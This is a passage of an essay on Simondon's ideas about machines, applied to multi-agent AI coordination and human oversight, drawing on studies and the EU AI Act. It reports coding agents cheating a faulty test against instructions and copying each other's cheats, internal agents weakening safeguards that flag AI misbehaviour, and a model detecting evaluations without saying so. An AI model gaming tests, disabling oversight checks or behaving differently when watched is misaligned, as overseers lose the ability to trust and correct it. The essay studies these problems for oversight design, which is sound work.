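Agents that coordinate other agents also have to deal with what those agents learn from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and failed every correct program. The instructions forbade special tricks to get past a test, and said an agent could write "ABORT" and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

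When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected".

In one experiment an AI reviewer did the labelling, which makes it the closest of the 17 to a test of an artificial coordinator. The reviewer was excellent at judging individual programs and approved only one cheat out of 172. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The record passed the rejected code to the next agent along with the label. A supervisor who checks agents one at a time would miss this kind of fault, which arises between them.

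Honest agents did better at stopping the spread. When one teammate in six had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning in the team's chat and to 2 after two. However, 82% still cheated if the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. Vaid also mentions a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to the group but had no way to stop it. The clinic's coordinator would have had the same problem without the power to change a booking.

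None of this shows that the problem was the lack of a human being. No experiment put a person in the reviewer's place, and a person who left rejected code in the record might have had the same result. The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It rejected the task of satisfying every test, which is at least a step towards questioning a problem. But the instructions had offered that option, so this is weak evidence that a machine can pose a problem unprompted.

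The experiments also bear on Simondon's contrast between two kinds of memory, although Vaid does not discuss him. Some agents went on to a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. Earlier experience had shaped how they approached a new problem, which Simondon thought only a living being's memory could do. The gap was much smaller, 39% against 32%, when the second problem went to a new agent that could read its predecessor's notes but not the earlier conversation. The notes were therefore much more like Simondon's tape recording.

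Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one planted fault, so the rates may differ greatly in other work. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A broader study by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems and identified fourteen kinds of failure. Roughly a third of the failures arose between agents, as when one withheld information or ignored what another had told it. Many of the rest came from poor instructions or weak checking of the result. Those systems used models that are now well out of date, but the study still shows that coordination was one large source of failure among several.

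Vaid proposes changing the arrangement. The system should accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, warnings should arrive before acceptance, and honest agents could have a way to reverse an acceptance. A person thought of these measures, as people thought of the rule for TCAS, but software could then carry them out. The experiments do not show whether an agent could itself have diagnosed the problem and redesigned the record.

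### Do people improve on AI working alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, although they usually did better than people without AI. This counts against the working claim as a general rule, because the rule implies that adding a person should usually improve the result.

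Within that average, the combination of a person and an AI tended to beat either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower performance, as happened with the physicians who used GPT-4. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, adding a person now lowers performance in more cases.

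Evidence from longer tasks better supports the need for a human coordinator. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was also a small part of the agents' work. But an intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it, and researchers may keep the planning for themselves because they enjoy it or because nobody has asked the agents to do it.

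In most of these studies, a person worked on a task with an AI system, as a partner or a user, rather than coordinating several machines. A direct test would give the same group of agents to a human coordinator, an AI coordinator, and a human who could change the arrangement but not intervene during the work. The Überlingen case suggests that the third might do best when decisions are fast, but that is a guess.

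### What is left of Simondon's claim

Simondon's best defence is that agents' success at set tasks does not count against the purpose claim or the moral claim. A success rate measures how often agents do what somebody asked, so even at a rate of 100%, somebody would still have had to set the tasks.

Suppose the van reaches the Lisbon clinic on time but brings 40 doses for 60 patients. The agents can calculate the consequences of any order of priority, and one might suggest a better order than the manager would. But the patients who go without can reasonably ask who decided, and expect an answer from someone with the standing to give it. Accuracy alone doesn't give an agent that standing. This is a good argument for the moral claim, and more reliable agents would not weaken it.

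There is also a practical argument for a human coordinator: a group of agents that maintains its own safeguards should have someone outside it who can check them. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. However, this argument supports having a supervisor outside the group, while Simondon wanted the person among the machines.

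Simondon's claim about purpose is harder to defend in the form he needs. *The Secret Life of Machines* argues that one machine's behaviour can be information for another only against some expectation of what the first should be doing, and that this expectation comes from people. But it also accepts that people can build such expectations into the machines. People could then supply the purpose and leave, like a council that sets the priorities for its traffic signals.

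The essay also claims that a machine's creators lay out all its goals in advance. Vaid's agents pursued a passing score by means their instructions forbade, so their goals were not just those in the instructions. One could reply that their training had already given them the goal of passing tests. But if every goal a machine turns out to have counts as one its makers laid out, no behaviour could count against the claim.

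The best objection to Simondon is that his claim, defended in this way, no longer has any consequences for engineering. An engineer could build the clinic's system without a human coordinator, and the purpose and moral claims would give her no reason to expect it to fail. *The Secret Life of Machines*, though sympathetic to Simondon, calls his contrast between the living and the machine "not so much an observation as a definition". It takes being alive to mean being able to redefine one's own goals, and it treats life as a way of interacting with one's surroundings that is not permanently closed to machines. But then a machine that could coordinate in the full sense would count as living, and the coordinator would no longer have to be human. Simondon himself wrote that "the integrative function of life can be ensured only by human beings", which is a much stronger claim that he needed to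 support.

The objection succeeds against the argument as Simondon presented it. He inferred from how open machines work that they need a human organizer, and later evidence does not support that inference. An engineer can still accept the moral claim, just as she accepts that a bridge should have a railing even if it would stand without one. But she needs moral reasons for it, and not all of them favor putting a person in the control room. Passengers are safer because ICAO's rule removes the controller's final authority in an emergency. People made that rule in advance, can answer for it, and can change it if it turns out to be wrong.

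## What the overseer must understand, and who must make it possible

Someone who is accountable for a system needs to understand it to some extent. Oversight researchers mostly want her to know what the system can do and where it is likely to fail. Simondon also wanted her to know what happens inside it. He regarded people without that knowledge as alienated from their machines, even if they operated them well.

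### Working a machine without knowing it

Simondon's factory worker, like the pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing, knows only what goes into the machine and what comes out. In *Simondon. Individu et collectivité*, Combes quotes Simondon's evidence that many modern factories separated setting a machine from running it, and forbade workers to set their own. The worker who first notices that parts are coming out crooked therefore has to leave the cause for someone else to fix.

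In a passage that Crevoisier and Widmaier reprint, Simondon says that a carpenter's plane, a simple hand tool, lifts a shaving and also lets the carpenter feel how it is coming away. If the shaving turns rough, the carpenter is cutting against the grain and can change direction. Simondon thought this feedback was why simple hand tools allow excellent work, while a power saw cuts the same way regardless of the wood.

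Simondon did not idealize manual labour, though. A brickmaker packs prepared clay into a mould and attends to both, but he cannot see how the clay takes shape inside. Combes connects this with Simondon's remark that such work reflects slavery, in which a free man gives one order for all the bricks of a type and a slave carries it out. The free man may know as little as the slave about what happens in the mould. A manager who tells an AI agent what sort of report she wants, and looks only at the result, is arguably in the free man's position.

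Simondon blamed this alienation on ignorance of machines, not on the machines themselves. He compared merely using a machine to using a book as a wedge. The book does a job, but nobody learns anything from it.

### Alienation without lost skill, and the reverse

This is a different problem from the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, and either can occur without the other.

Suppose an engineer designs the temperature controller for a chemical plant and then spends ten years in an office. She can still draw the whole control loop from memory, but if she has to run the plant by hand, she will do no better than a novice. She has lost a skill, but she isn't alienated in Simondon's sense.

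A man may feed the same press every day for ten years, do it faster than anyone else in the factory, and lose no skill. He is still the alienated worker Simondon describes if he has never seen under the cover and doesn't know why the setter chose the current pressure.

The engineer needs practice, and a lecture on the controller would not help her. The press operator needs an explanation of the press and permission to adjust it, and another year of feeding it would give him neither. His problem is also harder to notice, because his output looks fine until the press does something new. Someone who oversees an AI system may have both problems, and then neither refresher practice nor a course on how models work would be enough alone.

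### Education, ownership and repair

Simondon proposed starting with schools. He had taught physics at his school in Tours, along with philosophy, Greek, Latin and literature, and he wanted technical ideas to have the same place in general education as literary ones. He wanted every child to learn about self-regulation and also about positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, for example, the sound builds to a howl. A bank run works the same way, since each withdrawal frightens other customers into withdrawing. A few ideas like these apply to many machines, so they go out of date much more slowly than instructions for one product.

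Simondon thought such knowledge would change what people see. A radio relay on a mountain looks like a middling tower with a metal grille until they know that a beam runs from it through cloud and fog to a second tower on another mountain.

Simondon also wanted people to consider delayed effects, the subject of his disagreement with Wiener. His example in *Culture and technics* (1965) is people who chop wood to keep warm. They get heat at once, but a century later the pattern of rainfall has changed. Nobody could learn this by studying the axe, so the education he proposed would have to cover more than how a machine works inside.

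His second remedy was economic. He wanted a society in which people own, choose and maintain the machines they use. He thought that machines made for ignorant users were the most alienating. Choosing a machine gives people a reason to compare designs, and maintaining it gives them a reason to open it, but ownership alone gives them neither reason.

People must also be able to open the machine, as Simondon said they could with the locomotive, unlike the car. He calls an object closed if it is complete when it goes on sale, after which it can only wear out.

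"Open" here describes an object its owner can get inside, which is slightly different from its sense in "open machine", where it refers to the margin of indeterminacy. A traffic light on a fixed timer may come apart with a screwdriver even though it responds to no information, while a sealed phone responds to a great deal of information but has a battery its owner can't reach. Because a machine can have one kind of openness without the other, a buyer who wants both has to ask for both.

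### What oversight researchers ask for

Human-factors researchers have tended to ask for training, time, authority and displays that people can read. More recent work adds a job worth doing. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, start from four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider jointly necessary and sufficient for an effective overseer:

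- **Causal power.** She has the means to change what happens.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the system, its current state and the likely results of stepping in.
- **Self-control.** She is in charge of her own conduct, and not, for example, exhausted or drunk.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to do the job properly.

The education Simondon proposes would help with epistemic access, and the right to set and maintain a machine would add some causal power. He offers little help, however, for an overseer who understands the system perfectly but is falling asleep.

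To learn what would keep overseers engaged, Faas and colleagues ran four workshops, each with three people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. Each group met for two two-hour sessions. In the first, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed how it had gone. In the second, they built paper models of the screen they would have liked to use.

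Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or tired. Afterwards they preferred to concentrate on fewer answers, such as those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better time than the rest of the group. Another concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away.

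Participants in the discussions wanted to know what their job was, to understand the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with colleagues and even with the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these four needs with the SMART model, a general theory that good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, involves other people and makes tolerable demands. They produced a list of twelve things for designers to consider, such as how varied the work is and whether the screen shows what an intervention achieved.

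One participant thought that overseeing was hard because "you don't have much information about the system", and that the change of role would otherwise have been easier. This is close to Simondon's view that a person who carries tools competes with the machine. The participants knew little about how the AI graded, and they went back to competing with it.

Some groups' designs also bear on Simondon's complaint about workers forbidden to set their machines. These groups removed the button for changing a grade because it tempted them to grade everything again. Instead, they let the overseer give the AI new instructions and have it re-evaluate the tests. She can no longer correct a single result, but she can adjust the process that produces all of them, which is closer to what the factory workers lacked.

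The study involved only twelve people, aged 20 to 32, and one task without urgent decisions. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many wrong grades participants caught, and nobody used the paper screens for real work. The study is therefore evidence about what overseers want, which may differ from what makes them effective. Several participants wanted the AI to look like a colleague, and one group drew a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that such features may make an overseer rely on the AI too much.

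In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) want to teach oversight to everybody. They point out that most people meet AI in recommendation systems and social media, where no official overseer is present. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act call for effective oversight without defining it as a capacity that people can develop. They would build this capacity in schools, professional training and throughout adult life, and think this would cost less than constantly revising rules and audits.

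Simondon would have liked the scale of this, but not all of its content. Xie and Cullen mainly want people to pause, examine their own motives and restrain harmful demands on AI. They also describe technology as having no moral direction of its own, while much of Simondon's *Culture and technics* attacks the idea that technology is merely a means. His proposal is easier to check, since a teacher can find out in five minutes whether a pupil understands feedback. Xie and Cullen offer no data, and the instruments for measuring the capacity they describe are still in development.

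### When the makers cannot see inside either

Simondon's demand is hardest to meet with neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models. A mechanic can open a gearbox and see how it works, but an engineer who inspects a language model finds billions of numbers set by a training procedure rather than by a person.

Anthropic's interpretability team tries to work out what those numbers do. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms, but over the past year has moved towards research that should help with safety now or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

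Engineers can now read some of what happens inside a language model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model as a pair. One turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in words. The other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the description must have contained.

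This method found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings by independent methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions. In principle, the pair being trained could develop wording that allows accurate rebuilding but misleads a human reader. Lindsey's team uses tools that turn internal activity into text as a basis for monitoring, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

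Some researchers are more hopeful. Earlier work had found single neurons, the small units of a network, that seemed to have unrelated jobs, such as a famous one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread this evidence and can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, admires the work but notes that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether it applies to models whose designs are secret.

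Even if Cammarata is right, an account of every neuron might not give an overseer what she needs, just as someone can know every word in a contract and still not realize what it commits her to.

Simondon's demand also faces a deeper difficulty, because there may be no inventor's reasoning to recover from a language model's mechanisms. He thought that people who understand a machine grasp its inventor's thinking, fixed in a working structure. People invented the procedure for training a language model, but nobody thought up the particular mechanism by which the trained model writes a poem or grades a test.

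People can still understand the training. The model produces an answer, the procedure scores it, and small changes to the model's numbers make higher-scoring answers more likely. This is feedback, which Simondon wanted every child to know about. An overseer who knows that human approval was part of the score has a reason to look for mistakes that sound convincing. This knowledge is different from a record of the model's behaviour or an account of its neurons.

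### Is it enough to know what a system does?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They knew the dose, the usual effects and which patients should avoid it. An overseer arguably needs the same sort of knowledge about an AI system. Article 14 of the AI Act roughly reflects this view, since it calls for overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits.

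Tests can supply much of this knowledge without anyone looking inside the system. Suppose a grading system makes no serious mistakes on 300 randomly chosen tests. A system that made a serious mistake in one of every hundred grades would do that well only about 5% of the time, so the real rate of serious mistakes is probably below 1%.

The inference assumes that the tests resemble the system's later work and that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. The second assumption is safe for aspirin, which cannot detect that it is in a trial. But a model that recognizes an evaluation without saying so might behave better during it, and a perfect score would then be weak evidence about its later conduct. Reading the model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving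 problems without putting its reasoning into words.

Knowing how the system behaves is therefore probably enough for the people who check exam grades, as long as students can appeal and the questions don't change much. If an agent could do serious harm and may detect that it is being tested, someone also has to examine its internal workings. Specialists could do this instead of the overseer and tell her what they found, including how uncertain they are. Simondon wanted the person who works with the machine to have this knowledge herself, but with neural networks that is currently too much to ask, since the specialists don't fully have it either.

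### Who owns the machine

Combes's main objection is that Simondon plays down domination. Marx traced alienation to the relations of production, in which owners exploit and command workers. Simondon accepted that this economic alienation exists but thought ignorance of the machine went deeper. He even wrote that bankers were as alienated from machines as the new proletariat was. This is true in the sense that a banker may understand no more about a loom than the weaver does, but the weaver may lose her living, while the banker can sell his shares in the mill.

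The same weakness affects his explanation that workers smashed machines because they saw them as rivals. Combes objects that he never asks whether the workers were expressing anything else. The Luddites broke machinery in England between 1811 and 1817. A weaver of that time could have understood a new loom completely and still objected, with good reason, to what its owner would do with it.

*Introduction to Simondon* adds that his teaching programme takes the position of power for granted and trusts political institutions to be neutral. Whoever decides what children learn about machines may not be neutral, because they may work for a government that has recently bought such machines.

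In the work Combes discusses, Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher who drew on Simondon, also disagreed with him. Stiegler held that technical change runs structurally ahead of society, which then has to adjust. If so, Simondon's schools would always be teaching people about the previous generation of machines. Combes thinks Stiegler's view leaves no room for inventions that are social from the start. The eight-hour day might be an example, since no machine produced it.

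Simondon has a partial reply to Combes, much of which she supplies herself. He criticized the rule against workers setting their machines, wanted machines to belong to the people who use them, and said that work had to become "technical activity". Combes accepts that this calls for social change as well as new ideas. Knowledge also matters to anyone who gains power, since workers who took over a factory without knowing how to set the presses would still depend on the setters. This reply shows that education is necessary, but not that it would be enough. Simondon also mentions the change in ownership almost in passing.

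Simondon's later work doesn't help him much. In *Culture and technics*, he observes that new techniques often express the activity of more powerful groups, and that smaller groups revolt against them in the name of culture. He then reinterprets the conflict as one between two stages of technique, which is the kind of move Combes criticizes.

Simondon also identified a problem for his own remedy. As Combes explains, he thought people can replace a tool or make one themselves, but can only connect to a network and adapt to it, or stay out of it. Most AI systems reach their users through a network, so the company that runs the model can replace it overnight. An organization that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has more control, though it didn't train the model.

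### Three requirements an inspector could check

Regulators cannot easily enforce "understanding", but they could turn each of Simondon's remedies into something an inspector can observe.

| Remedy | Requirement | How to check it | What EU law already contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical education | The overseer can predict where the system will fail | Show her 40 new cases and compare her predictions with an untrained colleague's | Article 26 of the AI Act requires competence and training, but sets no such test |
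| Users who set their machines | The overseer can get a recurring fault corrected at its source | Plant a recurring fault and time how long it takes to stop | Article 14 covers overriding outputs and stopping the system, and Article 26 covers authority; neither expressly covers changing its settings |
| Objects open to repair | The organization can test an update first and return to the old version | Ask it to restore last month's version | A 2024 directive obliges manufacturers to repair listed goods such as washing machines and phones, which leaves out online AI services |

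The prediction test would also help settle the dispute about inner understanding. Researchers could teach one group of overseers how a system was trained and give another group only a record of its past mistakes. If the first group predicted new failures better, that would be evidence in Simondon's favor that knowing how a machine came to work as it does is useful in practice. If the groups did equally well, employers could skip that training.

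Giving an overseer the power to change settings also creates a risk. If she corrects one exam grade, she affects one student, but if she changes the grading instructions, she may affect every student and could weaken a safeguard without noticing. A second person should probably approve such changes, and the system should keep a record of them.

Returning to an old version can be dangerous too, for example if the update repaired a security flaw. A regulator could require notice of changes and a period in which both versions run, but make exceptions for urgent repairs. The provider would have to do most of this work. A school that buys a grading service can train its teachers, but it can't make the provider keep last month's model available unless a contract or a law gives it that right.
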